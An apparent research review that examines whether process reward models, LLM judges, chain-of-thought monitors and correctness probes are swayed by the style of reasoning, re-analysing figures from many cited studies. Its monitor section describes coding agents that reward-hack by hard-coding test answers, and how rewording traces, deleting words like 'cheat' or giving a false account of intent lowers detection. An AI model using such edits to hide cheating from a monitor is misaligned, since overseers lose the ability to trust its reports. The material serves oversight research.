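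Zou and colleagues also compared thinking traces with the polished responses that follow them. They used the 72B version of the Qwen PRM to select 1,000 training examples from 59,000 twice, once by scoring the traces and once by scoring only the responses. A model trained on the second selection did slightly better, with 77.8% against 77.0% on MATH500 and 40.9% against 39.4% on a set of science questions. The researchers take this as confirmation that the PRM is better suited to final responses. But the differences are three or four questions on each test, and the responses differ from the traces in content as well as style, since they are less informal and also leave out the dead ends.

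A PRM built for long traces can also learn shortcuts. ReasonFlux-PRM's step labels combine GPT-4o's judgement of a step's quality with two measures of how similar the step is to the final response and to the previous step. A wrong step on the right topic could score well on both similarity measures.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a reward model, TRM, entirely on pairs of traces with correct answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better trace in each pair. Repetition and needless hedging counted against a trace, but so did unsupported claims, so the labels mix style with substance. TRM's preferences matched these labels on 88.6% of held-out pairs, compared with 62.5% for ReasonFlux-PRM and 46.3% for the Qwen PRM. TRM had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of labels. Since all the answers were correct,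 the Qwen PRM's low figure doesn't mean that it missed wrong ones.

TRM's training data included no traces with wrong answers, but TRM was still good at avoiding them. When it chose among 16 traces by Qwen3-8B, one of the models that the Qwen PRM had failed to help, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 44.7% to 64.0%. One likely reason is that traces that digress and repeat themselves are more often wrong, so a detector can improve accuracy considerably by favouring tidy ones. A comparison with a rule that picks the shortest trace would show how much of the gain depends on anything besides length.

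## Language-model judges and the look of careful reasoning

Unlike a PRM, a judge isn't trained on labelled steps, but it could have learned to trust careful-sounding phrases because its general training included many good answers introduced by them. Experiments show that judges accept many wrong answers when plausible reasoning comes with them, but there is less evidence that the wording itself is responsible.

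### "Let me think" between two answers

In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) added text that imitates reasoning, then asked judges to choose the better of two answers. Their benchmark, THEATER, uses six kinds of added text.

| Kind | Position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Between the answers | "wait… wait… wait…" |
| Thinking | Between the answers | "Let me think." |
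| Second thoughts | Between the answers | "However, on the second thought." |
| Shallow argument | After both answers | Most experts agree that B is correct |
| Longer argument | After both answers | B could hold in a non-standard number system |
| Fake reflection | After both answers | A seemed right at first, but B now seems better |

In one example, "Let me think." appears between "2+2=4" and "2+2=5". The phrase contains no information about either answer, so it shouldn't affect the choice.

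The judges were seven standard models, including GPT-4o, and ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o1 and GPT-5. They judged four sets of preference pairs, in which one response is preferred, and four sets of factual questions, with 100 items in each set. The next table gives averages for the three short cues over the four sets of each type.

| Judges | Preference pairs | Factual questions |
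|---|---|---|
| Standard models | 73.8% → 66.4% | 86.0% → 82.5% |
| Reasoning models | 68.8% → 63.7% | 81.5% → 78.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable, with sharper drops on preferences. For the short cues, these averages point the other way, since standard models lost more accuracy on both types of question. (For the most affected set, Truthy-DPO, the paper lists average drops of 14% and 10%. The accuracies it gives imply 9 and 6 percentage points, so the listed figures are probably relative.)

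Reasoning models changed their choices more often, keeping the same choice in about 75% of preference pairs, compared with 80% for standard models. Their accuracy fell less, however, so many of their changes must have been from wrong to right. Some of the changes were probably random, because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, at which the same prompt can produce different answers. Wang and colleagues don't report how often a judge changed its choice when it received the same prompt twice.

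When "let me think" was tested on the history questions, accuracy fell most for o1-mini, from 77% to 67%. The model changed its choice on 38 of the 100 questions, which means that 24 went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. A split that uneven could easily be chance. GPT-4o lost one point and DeepSeek-R1 gained four. The figures reported for o1 can't all be right, because its accuracy couldn't have fallen six points if only 4% of its choices changed.

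In all the tests of short cues, the wrong answer came second, so a cue that simply drew attention to whatever followed it would lower accuracy. The same cue might have raised accuracy if the right answer had come second. The cue "However, on the second thought" is also more than style, because between two answers it reads as if the writer had retracted the first.

Answer order may also explain a strange result for o1-mini. With short cues, it scored 97 to 99% on Truthy-DPO, where no other judge scored above 78%. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. When the prompt for the second-thoughts cue also told the judge to reflect on its reasoning, o1-mini's accuracy fell from 99% to 20%. This drop accounts for the paper's finding that self-reflection can lower reasoning models' accuracy on preferences by 8 points. The average for the other nine stays at about 65%.

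Arguments for the wrong answer reduced accuracy far more on factual questions. The paper gives full results for two sets, Truthy-DPO and chemistry. Standard models chose the right chemistry answer in 78% of pairs without added text, but in only 39–43% when an argument for the wrong answer followed. Reasoning models fell from 76% to 55–59%. The comparison between tests with and without arguments is approximate because the order of the answers was random in the tests with arguments. With arguments added, the two groups were much closer on Truthy-DPO, where standard models scored 49–60% and reasoning models 44–60%.

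An abstract for an earlier version, *Reasoning Models Can be Easily Hacked by Fake Reasoning Bias*, describes a trade-off in which reasoning models are weaker on preferences but more robust on facts. The chemistry results support the claim about facts, probably because a reasoning model can work out the chemistry itself. There is little evidence that reasoning models are weaker on preferences, at least on Truthy-DPO, where they were at most 5 points behind.

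Even GPT-5 chose the right chemistry answer in only 58 to 64% of pairs with an argument, compared with 83 to 94% of pairs with a short cue. But "most experts agree" is a false claim, so a judge that believes it is too trusting of content. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) also shows a difference between the effects of wording and claims. Changing only the presentation of web agents' reasoning raised the rate at which judges accepted failed tasks as successes by 5 to 10 percentage points, while false claims of progress raised it by 20 to 30 points for two of the judges.

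The newest judges in THEATER are the GPT-5 models of August 2025. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used newer models to grade legal reasoning about human rights cases, but it didn't test their response to style. The correlation between the model's ratings and the human consensus on how comprehensively each step was carried out was 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7. These low correlations don't necessarily mean that the judges were poor, because nearly all the human ratings fell in a narrow range. After correcting for this, agreement among the three human raters was barely above chance, although 87% of their ratings were within one point of each other.

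### Wrong answers that come with their reasoning

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested a more ordinary situation than THEATER, whose added text belonged to neither answer. Their judge saw an answer either alone or with the reasoning that produced it. They took 500 questions from each of four sets: Natural Questions (NQ), which asks for single facts; HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts; and the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH500. The judge had to reply immediately that it was either certain the answer was correct or uncertain, and a reply of "certain" counted as accepting the answer.

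The paper's "overconfidence" figures are shares of all answers, so they depend on how many answers were wrong. The table converts them into shares of the wrong answers, and converts the figures for right answers into shares of the right answers. Each cell shows the share the judge accepted, first without the reasoning and then with it. All the answers are Qwen3-8B's on NQ, and only 23.2% of them were right.

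| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 92% | 90% → 97% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |

The two small judges accepted almost everything once they saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues think that reasoning can mislead weak judges because it often stays coherent after an early mistake. In their example, a trace connects a Green Day song with the wrong album and then names the wrong person. The researchers class the other three judges as strong and find that they can sometimes use the reasoning to catch errors. But Claude and DeepSeek also rejected many more right answers when they saw it. Claude judged 75.8% of answers correctly without the reasoning and 84.0% with it. Rejecting every answer would have been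 correct 76.8% of the time, because most of the answers were wrong. With the reasoning, the gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers narrowed from 62 points to 48 for Claude and grew from 46 to 52 for DeepSeek. Much of the strong judges' apparent improvement therefore came from being stricter with all answers, right or wrong.

The strong judges were no longer strict when the answers and reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a better model. On NQ, GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers when they appeared alone and 87% when the reasoning came with them. Claude's acceptance rate rose from 12% to 63%, and DeepSeek's, when judging its own work, rose from 18% to 94%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong.

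Style could explain that, but better reasoning also contains more specific claims, which a judge without the relevant knowledge can't easily check. Rewriting Qwen3-8B's wrong reasoning in DeepSeek's style, with the same claims, would help separate the two explanations. If the strong judges then accepted many more of Qwen's wrong answers, style would be the more likely cause.

The division into weak and strong judges is also less clear in mathematics. On GSM8K, only 30 of Qwen3-8B's 500 answers were wrong, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right 94% of the time. Tu and colleagues therefore made a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers from MATH500. Showing the reasoning raised the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-8B accepted from 53% to 84%. GPT-4o accepted one of the 70 wrong answers without the reasoning and six with it. DeepSeek's rate rose from 83% to 87%, making it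 about as lenient as the smallest Qwen model, while Claude's fell from 70% to 54%.

Tu and colleagues also edited the reasoning directly. To disrupt the fluency of traces on NQ, they inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. This time, 44.8% of the answers were right.

| Judge | Original reasoning | Irrelevant facts first | Irrelevant facts last |
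|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The figures are the percentage of all answers that the judge accepted. DeepSeek accepted only 1% when the facts came at the start, so it must have rejected at least 97% of the right answers. The edit did not affect whether an answer was right, so this is a clear failure for a judge of answers.

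This result is weaker evidence about fluency, because each inserted sentence is fluent and the edit disrupts only relevance. A trace that opens with the number of bones in the human skeleton looks like the work of a malfunctioning model, and a careful person might trust it less too. Making all four facts false lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate further, to 47.6%, but raised GPT-4o's slightly, from 18.4% to 23.4%. For GPT-4o at least, the presence of odd material evidently mattered more than whether it was true.

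### Altered steps and procedural phrases

A judge of steps has to assess the reasoning, which a judge of answers can sometimes ignore. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) ran a corruption test on 450 solutions from PRM800K in which people had marked every step as correct. A language model rewrote one middle step in each solution so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps but still sounded natural. One rewrite changed "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

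In the first task, the judge received the solution up to the step in question and had to decide whether that step followed. In the second, it received the whole solution and had to find the first bad step. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the unaltered solutions to count false alarms.

| Judge | Caught the altered step | False alarms on the original step | Found the altered step in the whole solution | False alarms on whole solutions |
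|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek caught the most altered steps, but it also rejected almost 30% of the originals. All three judges did much worse with whole solutions, reporting an error in 40 to 55% of the sound ones. A judge that trusted tidy mathematics would have accepted more of these, since they were just as tidy as before.

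A third task is more consistent with this. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from solutions and asked judges to rate how much of the necessary reasoning was present, on a scale from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps missing, the judges' average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges mistook surface coherence for completeness. The reference rating was 2.2, but it came from GPT-4.1, which had seen the original solution and the deleted steps. A judge that hadn't seen them might fill in a gap without noticing it. Human ratings of the shortened solutions would show whether the judges were unusually generous.

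Mittal and Arike also examined the altered steps that o4-mini wrongly accepted in the first task. These steps contained many procedural phrases, such as "let", "cancel", "substitute" and "just need". The steps it caught were more likely to contain fractions, square roots and words such as "equal" and "sum". The density of mathematical symbols was 0.235 in the caught steps and 0.139 in the accepted ones. Because o4-mini missed only 8% of the altered steps, the accepted group has just 36 steps.

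This could be a style shortcut, since a judge might accept a step that begins "Let us substitute" because it sounds competent. But procedural steps also give a judge less to check. If a step adds 19x, the judge can check it against an equation that requires subtracting 19x. If a rewrite only changes which equation to substitute into, the new step may be a clumsier plan without being wrong.

Mittal and Arike don't report having people check the rewritten steps, so some of the 36 misses may not be mistakes. They argue that the errors are real because all three judges caught 79.8% of the rewrites. That is reasonable for those steps, but it isn't evidence about the steps that a judge accepted. They attribute the pattern to whether a step can be verified symbolically, which seems the simpler explanation.

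A restyling test could help show whether the phrases themselves lead o4-mini to accept false steps. The test would add "let us now substitute" or "we just need to" to the start of altered steps that o4-mini had caught, leaving the false equation unchanged. If o4-mini then accepted many of them, the phrases would be the cause. Shihab and colleagues tried a similar edit on PRMs, adding "clearly" and other confident phrases to the start of steps, and it had almost no effect, though judges may respond differently.

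### Which steps change the outcome

People who read a trace often want to know which steps mattered, as well as whether they were sound. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) begins with two self-checks from the same geometry trace. In one, the model writes that it may have "made an error in the problem setup". In the other, it names "the coordinate assignment for point A" as a possible error. The first check did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

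To measure this, Du and colleagues had the model continue its trace 50 times from each point and counted how often it reached the same final answer as the original. If V is that share before a step and Q is the share after it, the step's importance is

A = Q − V.

They called a step important if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of the steps in the main test set, written by Qwen3-1.7B, met this standard.

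Four Qwen models then served as judges. Each received the question, the correct answer, the whole trace and one step, and estimated the step's importance. The researchers ranked the steps by these estimates and calculated the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of important steps among those near the top of the ranking. The best judge scored 0.065, compared with about 0.02 for a random ranking. A perfect judge would score only about 0.6, because 50 continuations give a noisy measure of importance.

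Training helped mainly on traces with wrong answers. Models trained on measured values scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those traces and only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces with right answers. Du and colleagues point out that the higher scores may partly reflect an easy cue. In traces with wrong answers, the important step is often the one that gives the final answer, and a model can recognise that step without following the mathematics.

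A step's importance in this sense depends on what else the model might have written. A step can be essential to the argument and still have an importance of zero, if the model would almost always have written it or reached the same result another way. The trace doesn't show these alternatives, so even an expert mathematician might do badly at the task. The low scores therefore don't mean that style misled the judges, or that they would be bad at finding errors.

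The result is a problem for anyone who assumes that careful-looking steps are the important ones. A judge has some reason to pay special attention to expressions of doubt and self-checks, because they were important more often than other kinds of step in right answers from the models that Du and colleagues ran without a separate thinking mode. But important steps were rare overall, and the two self-checks in the geometry trace show how similar a useful one and a useless one can look.

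It also matters for PRMs whose labels come from counting successful completions, since those labels estimate the same kind of chance, usually from far fewer continuations. When Du and colleagues measured the chance of a correct answer instead of the chance of the original answer, their trained models scored only 0.028 to 0.092. A PRM can therefore predict well whether a solution will succeed, perhaps from the difficulty of the question, and still be poor at identifying the step that decided the outcome.

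## Chain-of-thought monitors when the wording changes

A chain-of-thought monitor usually checks whether a model is cheating or following a hint it should ignore, while a judge mostly checks whether reasoning is right. The clearest evidence for the monitor is often what the model writes about its own plans, so it is hard to change the wording of a trace without also changing the evidence.

### Three kinds of edit

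Suppose a coding agent has to write a sorting function, and its reasoning trace includes the sentence "The tests only check two lists, so I'll cheat and hard-code the answers." The table shows three ways to edit that sentence.

| Edit | The trace now says | What changes | If the monitor stops flagging the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-meaning rewording | Just two lists get tested, so I'll cheat by hard-coding the results | Style | It depends on style |
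| Removing tell-tale words | The tests only check two lists, so I'll hard-code the answers | Style and some substance | It depends on the words, or on the admission they made |
| Different account of intent | I'll return fixed answers for now and write the real function later | Substance | It believes what the trace claims |

Only the first edit changes style alone. Removing the word "cheat" still lets a careful reader see the plan to hard-code the answers, but it also removes the admission that this breaks the rules. The third edit adds a false claim. A monitor misled by that claim relies too heavily on what the trace says, which is a serious weakness but not a response to style. If the verdict stays the same after an edit, it may be based on other evidence, such as the commands the agent ran.

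*A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) reports that rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning cut one monitor's catch rate from 91% to 85% in cases where only the reasoning reveals misconduct. That is a difference of two cases out of 33, and changing the account of intent had a far larger effect.

### Removing tell-tale words

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of how vocabulary affects monitors, using 3,632 runs in which coding agents passed a task's tests without doing the intended work and 2,352 honest runs. GPT-5.4 rated each run's suspiciousness from 0 to 1. It also rated two edited versions of the cheating runs, one without explicit mentions of hacking and one without any of the agent's commentary.

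| Version of the cheating runs | Caught at 5% false positives | AUROC | Average suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Mentions of hacking removed | 62% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| All commentary removed | 44% | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Some of the drop from 82% to 62% probably comes from hiding an instruction rather than from changing the vocabulary. The agents cheated because their prompt told them to look for ways around the tests. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) explains that the original version still shows this instruction and the edited versions don't. On the original runs, a classifier that only counted the words in the first two actions reached an AUROC of about 0.97, the same as GPT-5.4.

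Another flaw has the opposite effect. Belenky and colleagues found that 34% of the runs without explicit mentions of hacking still referred to the agent's assignment, for instance by describing the task as adversarial testing. They tuned their filter to flag doubtful cases, so the true share may be lower.

The catch rate also makes the change look larger than the scores do. Average suspicion fell only from 0.96 to 0.91, compared with 0.18 for honest runs. The 18% of original runs that escaped must have averaged at least about 0.77, since the overall average was 0.96 and no run could score above 1. The threshold was therefore above 0.77, so high that a slightly lower score is enough for a run to escape.

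Belenky and colleagues also trained a small detector on the edited runs. On 442 test runs, it caught 91% of the cheating at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4. Removing or shuffling the markers that separate commands from commentary lowered its AUROC by at most 0.005. After another model reworded 30 of the caught runs in neutral technical language, the detector still caught 23. The rewording test included only runs the detector had already caught, so random changes in its scores could only lower that number.

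This detector may have learned a style shortcut that the tests don't reveal. A language model rewrote every cheating run in the detector's training data but none of the honest ones, so the detector could partly be recognising that model's prose. Its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.62 without the natural-language text, but one would expect a drop whether it relied on the text's style or its substance. Having the same model rewrite some honest runs and checking whether the detector flags them would help settle the question.

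### Rewording the instructions and rewording the trace

The wording of a monitor's prompt can also change. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B monitor that receives a trace and a description of what to look for. They paired each trace with one description that fitted it and one that didn't, and measured how often the monitor scored the fitting one higher. Rewording the descriptions changed that rate by at most 0.03 in any of the five categories tested.

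The edits were tiny, changing "Whether" to "Assess whether" and "Applied when" to "Applied if". The trace stayed identical, so the result doesn't show how sensitive the monitor is to the way a model writes its reasoning. The comparison also hides a weakness in the sabotage category. There the fitting description scored 1.00 on average, but a description of a different kind of sabotage from the one in the trace still scored 0.83.

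In a separate test, Yan and colleagues rewrote the traces in more neutral wording and removed explicit cues. They scored each monitor from 0 to 100 by multiplying the share of positive cases it caught by the share of negative cases it cleared, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0. With specific descriptions, the average score over 11 categories fell from 69.6 to 63.5. Most of that drop came from sycophancy, where the score fell from 74.7 to 34.0. The sabotage score fell by about 11 points, and scores in the other categories with detailed results changed by about 4 points or less.

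This edit was supposed to preserve meaning, but that may be impossible for sycophancy. In one of the paper's examples, the model chooses answer B "according to the insider". Without that phrase, the trace no longer shows why the model chose B, and even a perfect monitor might not flag it. The edit therefore belongs with those that remove tell-tale words. Having people label the rewritten traces would show how much of the evidence remains.

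### Mentioning a hint and rejecting it

A monitor that responds to vocabulary can also flag honest work. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. In one trace, the model's analysis pointed to B, but metadata in the prompt listed C as the answer. The model wrote "Maybe the metadata is wrong" and kept B, but the monitor flagged the trace for relying on the metadata.

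The main monitor was Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. For the six models, the average false-alarm rate ranged from 31% to 59% and the average miss rate from 1% to 4%, both as shares of all runs. Yang, Wu and colleagues calculated them as

false alarms = F × K,
misses = (1 − F) × C,

where F is the share of all runs that the monitor flagged, K the share in which the model kept its original answer, and C the share in which it switched to the hinted one.

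These formulas use the same F for honest and misled runs, as if the monitor flagged both equally often, rather than counting actual false alarms and misses. A monitor that flagged most runs at random would produce the same pattern of many false alarms and few misses. For Qwen3-14B, the miss rate was 2.3%. If the model switched to the hinted answer in about 20% of runs, roughly what the paper reports for its larger models, the monitor must have flagged about 89% of all runs (1 − 0.023/0.20).

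With so many flags, it is hard to tell what caused them. The false-alarm rate covers every run in which the model kept its answer, including those that never mention the hint. The paper also reports how often models acknowledge a hint, but only for runs in which they used it, so that figure doesn't show how often they rejected one. The evidence that merely mentioning a hint causes false alarms therefore consists of examples, and other examples suggest different causes. One monitor mistook the hint for the answer key and objected that the model had contradicted it. In another case, the monitor called a hesitant chemistry solution circular, and may have been reacting to its style.

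The GPT-5.4 monitor in Belenky and colleagues' tests may have the same problem. Its median suspicion score was 0.94 for runs in which an agent had been told to cheat but didn't earn a reward by cheating, compared with 0.05 for ordinary honest runs. The researchers describe the agents told to cheat in these runs as having refused, but about half of them earned no reward at all, and some may have tried to cheat and failed. The median could therefore be that high even if the monitor gave low scores to most of the honest solutions.

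Clearer instructions might prevent some of these false alarms. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives its monitor four possible verdicts and counts a detection only when the verdict is that a hint meaningfully influenced the answer. If the model notes a hint but then gives a different answer, that doesn't count. Yan and colleagues likewise label a trace as negative if the model notices a user's doubts but sticks to its answer. Rerunning Yang, Wu and colleagues' monitor on the same traces with the four verdicts would show how many of its false alarms came from the prompt.

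### How much the model writes

Yang, Wu and colleagues also tried eight methods that make Qwen3-4B write more or less. Methods that produced longer outputs tended to produce more acknowledgements of the hint (a correlation of 0.63) and fewer misses. Eight methods is a small sample, though, and they differ in more than length. As the title of *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* suggests, shorter traces are not always harder to monitor.

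In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to flag runs in which a coding agent acknowledges a conflict and carries on without resolving it. In one such run, the agent notices that two links in its result contradict a rule in the task, and simply reverses them. Claude flagged 16 of 44 runs by a Qwen model. Of those 16, 15 failed the task (94%), compared with 13 of the other 28 (46%).

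The researchers then divided the runs into three groups by how much reasoning the agent wrote. In the middle and high groups, flagged runs failed 40 points more often than unflagged ones. In the low group, flagged runs failed 31 points less often.

The reversal on short traces comes from a single run, so it doesn't show that the detector works backwards there. Only one flagged run in the whole set succeeded. It must be in the short-trace group, because flagged runs can't have a lower failure rate than unflagged runs in a group where every flagged run failed. The published percentages are consistent only if it was the only flagged run in that group and 4 of the other 13 runs failed, which gives failure rates of 0% for flagged runs and 31% for unflagged runs.

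In the same reconstruction, length alone separated failures from successes slightly better than the detector did. Of the 14 runs with up to about 900 characters of reasoning, 4 failed (29%), compared with 24 of the 30 longer runs (80%). That is a gap of 51 points, against 47 for the detector. Counting words such as "however" and "contradicts" also gave a gap of 51 points. Agents probably write more when a task is hard. The detector still seems to add something among the longer runs, where all 15 flagged runs failed but only 9 of the 15 unflagged ones did.

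The results for a second model, Gemma, don't show the same pattern. The gap was 20 points over 43 runs, which could easily be chance. It was +38, −12 and +30 points in the least, middle and most verbose groups. Thirteen of the agents in the least verbose group wrote no reasoning, so the +38 depends on one or two flagged runs.

Pandya and colleagues also reworded eight flagged Qwen runs to soften the language of conflict, and the detector still flagged all eight. This is encouraging, but with only eight runs the true rate could be as low as 63%, and Claude did both the rewording and the judging. The researchers didn't test for false alarms by adding words like "however" to unflagged runs. They also had no human labels to show whether the flagged runs contained unresolved conflicts.

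### Missing information and failed extraction

A monitor can miss misconduct because the trace contains no evidence of it or because the monitor overlooks the evidence. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, express the difference with mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace, and Y the property to detect, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. If δ is the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the trace as well as the prompt, then

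0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the information the trace adds about Y. If it is zero, the trace can't help any monitor. If it is 0.02 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), the gain is at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that training a model to reason briefly can discard this information, because a trace can be sufficient for the task and still omit what a monitor needs.

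Real monitors fall short of the ideal one in two ways. The first is what Anwar and colleagues call the information gap, where the monitor misinterprets the trace and so predicts the model's output poorly. The second is elicitation error, where the monitor would misjudge the property even if it knew the output, perhaps because it doesn't recognise hard-coded answers as cheating. If G and E are the sizes of these two errors, the loss of accuracy is at most √(2(G + E)). Both errors are failures to extract information that is in the trace; despite its name, the information gap does not refer to information missing from it.

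Relying on style shortcuts is also a failure of extraction. Rewording that preserves meaning leaves the claims in place, so an ideal monitor would do just as well unless the wording was itself a clue. If a real monitor does worse, it wasn't using the claims properly. But removing tell-tale words can also remove information, so a lower catch rate in *Terminal Wrench* or *OwlSight* could come from either the lost information or the monitor's poor use of the claims. The framework is less useful when accounts of intent change, because it assumes that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. It would treat two agents that produce the same output for different reasons as the same.

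An experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* nearly rules out missing information as the cause of its monitors' errors. Three OpenAI models voted on whether DeepSeek-14B's analyses of 59 possible security flaws were correct, partly correct or incorrect. They had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. Their verdict was right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well, so the material contained usable evidence.

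In one case, all three models on the jury accepted a claim that null characters hidden in a text would cause a memory overflow. The claim is false because all the functions involved stop at the first null character. The jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, counting those by two other models. Stricter instructions made it reject almost everything, including sound analyses. Fluent technical prose may have misled the jury, but a lack of security knowledge would explain the same errors, and the experiment didn't vary the wording.

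## Correctness probes compared with classifiers that see only the text

Correctness probes, like monitors, can respond to style, because hidden states also encode the text's length, layout and vocabulary. One check is to give the same task to a classifier that sees only the text and measure how much better the probe does. Another is to remove these surface features from the hidden states before probing them, which is harder to do properly.

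### A perfect score that fell to chance

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe to distinguish three types of reasoning. They took 250 questions each from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). They recorded Qwen3-14B's hidden states at the end of each prompt, before the model wrote anything. At layer 32 of 40, the probe classified every question correctly.

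They then used residualisation, which subtracts from the hidden states whatever a regression can predict from unwanted variables. If h is a hidden state and ĥ is the regression's prediction of it, the probe receives only the residual,

r = h − ĥ.

The unwanted variables were the question's source dataset, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. The probe's accuracy on the residuals was about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. The researchers conclude that the original separation was "entirely driven by format confounds".

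That result was practically certain in advance. Each type of reasoning came from a single dataset, so the dataset and the type are the same label under two names. An invented example, with one number from the hidden state and two questions per dataset, shows what happens when a regression removes the dataset:

| Dataset and type | Values | Average | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA, deductive | 7, 9 | 8 | −1, +1 |
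| ARC, inductive | 3, 5 | 4 | −1, +1 |
| αNLI, abductive | 0, 2 | 1 | −1, +1 |

The regression subtracts each dataset's average, so all three groups end up with an average of zero. Sahoo and colleagues' probe was a logistic regression, and when every class has the same average, the best fit for such a model gives its input no weight. The subtraction removes the gap between 8 and 4 whether it came from the layout of the questions or from a real difference in how the model reasons.

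The same problem arises in a milder form whenever the unwanted variables are correlated with the label. If they explain a share R² of the variation in the label, a linear probe on the residuals can explain at most 1 − R² of it. Here R² was 1, so the probe could explain none of it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the dataset among the variables may have removed genuine signal, and they suggest that future work regress out only the option count and response length.

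They also report a supporting figure that looks wrong: 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that uses only the number of options. The αNLI questions have two options and the others have four, so such a classifier can identify all 250 αNLI questions. If it then labels every four-option question deductive, it gets another 250 right, for 500 out of 750, or 66.7%. Option count therefore separates the types much better than the paper reports. It can't fully explain the probe's accuracy, though, because the probe remained nearly perfect on the four-option questions alone.

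Two further experiments leave the question largely unresolved. The researchers compared each written answer with descriptions of the three types, and the closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. They treat this as close to chance, but with 750 answers it is about five standard errors above the chance rate of 33.3%. They also tried to change the model's reasoning by pushing its hidden states from one type towards another. This worked no better than pushing in random directions (p = 0.286), but the test used at most 15 questions.

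So the study shows that its design can't distinguish format from reasoning, but not which one the probe used. The perfect score is still poor evidence of separate modes of reasoning, because science questions and logic puzzles use different words, so a classifier that only counted words would probably also have scored close to 100%.

### Eleven features of the text

Correctness is easier to study because every dataset contains both right and wrong answers. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, ran one of the largest comparisons, using 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. Their probe, a small transformer, received hidden states from two layers at each step of a trace and predicted whether the final answer was right.

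The text baseline used eleven features of the trace. It sorted sentences into roles such as deriving, verifying and backtracking by matching lists of cue words. The features included how common these roles were, how often one followed another, the position of the final answer, and the number and average length of the sentences. None of them requires checking any mathematics. The classifier combined the features with gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

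| AUROC for predicting a right answer | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text features, gradient boosting | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Text features plus the probe's score | 0.815 | 0.813 |
| Probe, after removing five variables | 0.729 | 0.722 |

Before evaluating the probes, the researchers decided that a probe would count as using information from the hidden states only if it beat the best baseline by at least 0.05. This probe led by about 0.036 at both sizes, short of that threshold. The lead is statistically clear, but out of every 1,000 pairs of one right and one wrong trace, the probe ranks only about 36 more correctly than the baseline does.

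Whether the probe passes depends on how strong the baseline is. Against the logistic regression, the probe would have led by 0.059 and 0.071 and passed the test at both sizes. A stronger text classifier, such as a language model fine-tuned on the traces, might narrow the gap further or close it. The 0.05 threshold guards against small leads that a stronger classifier might erase, but no fixed threshold can make up for a weak baseline.

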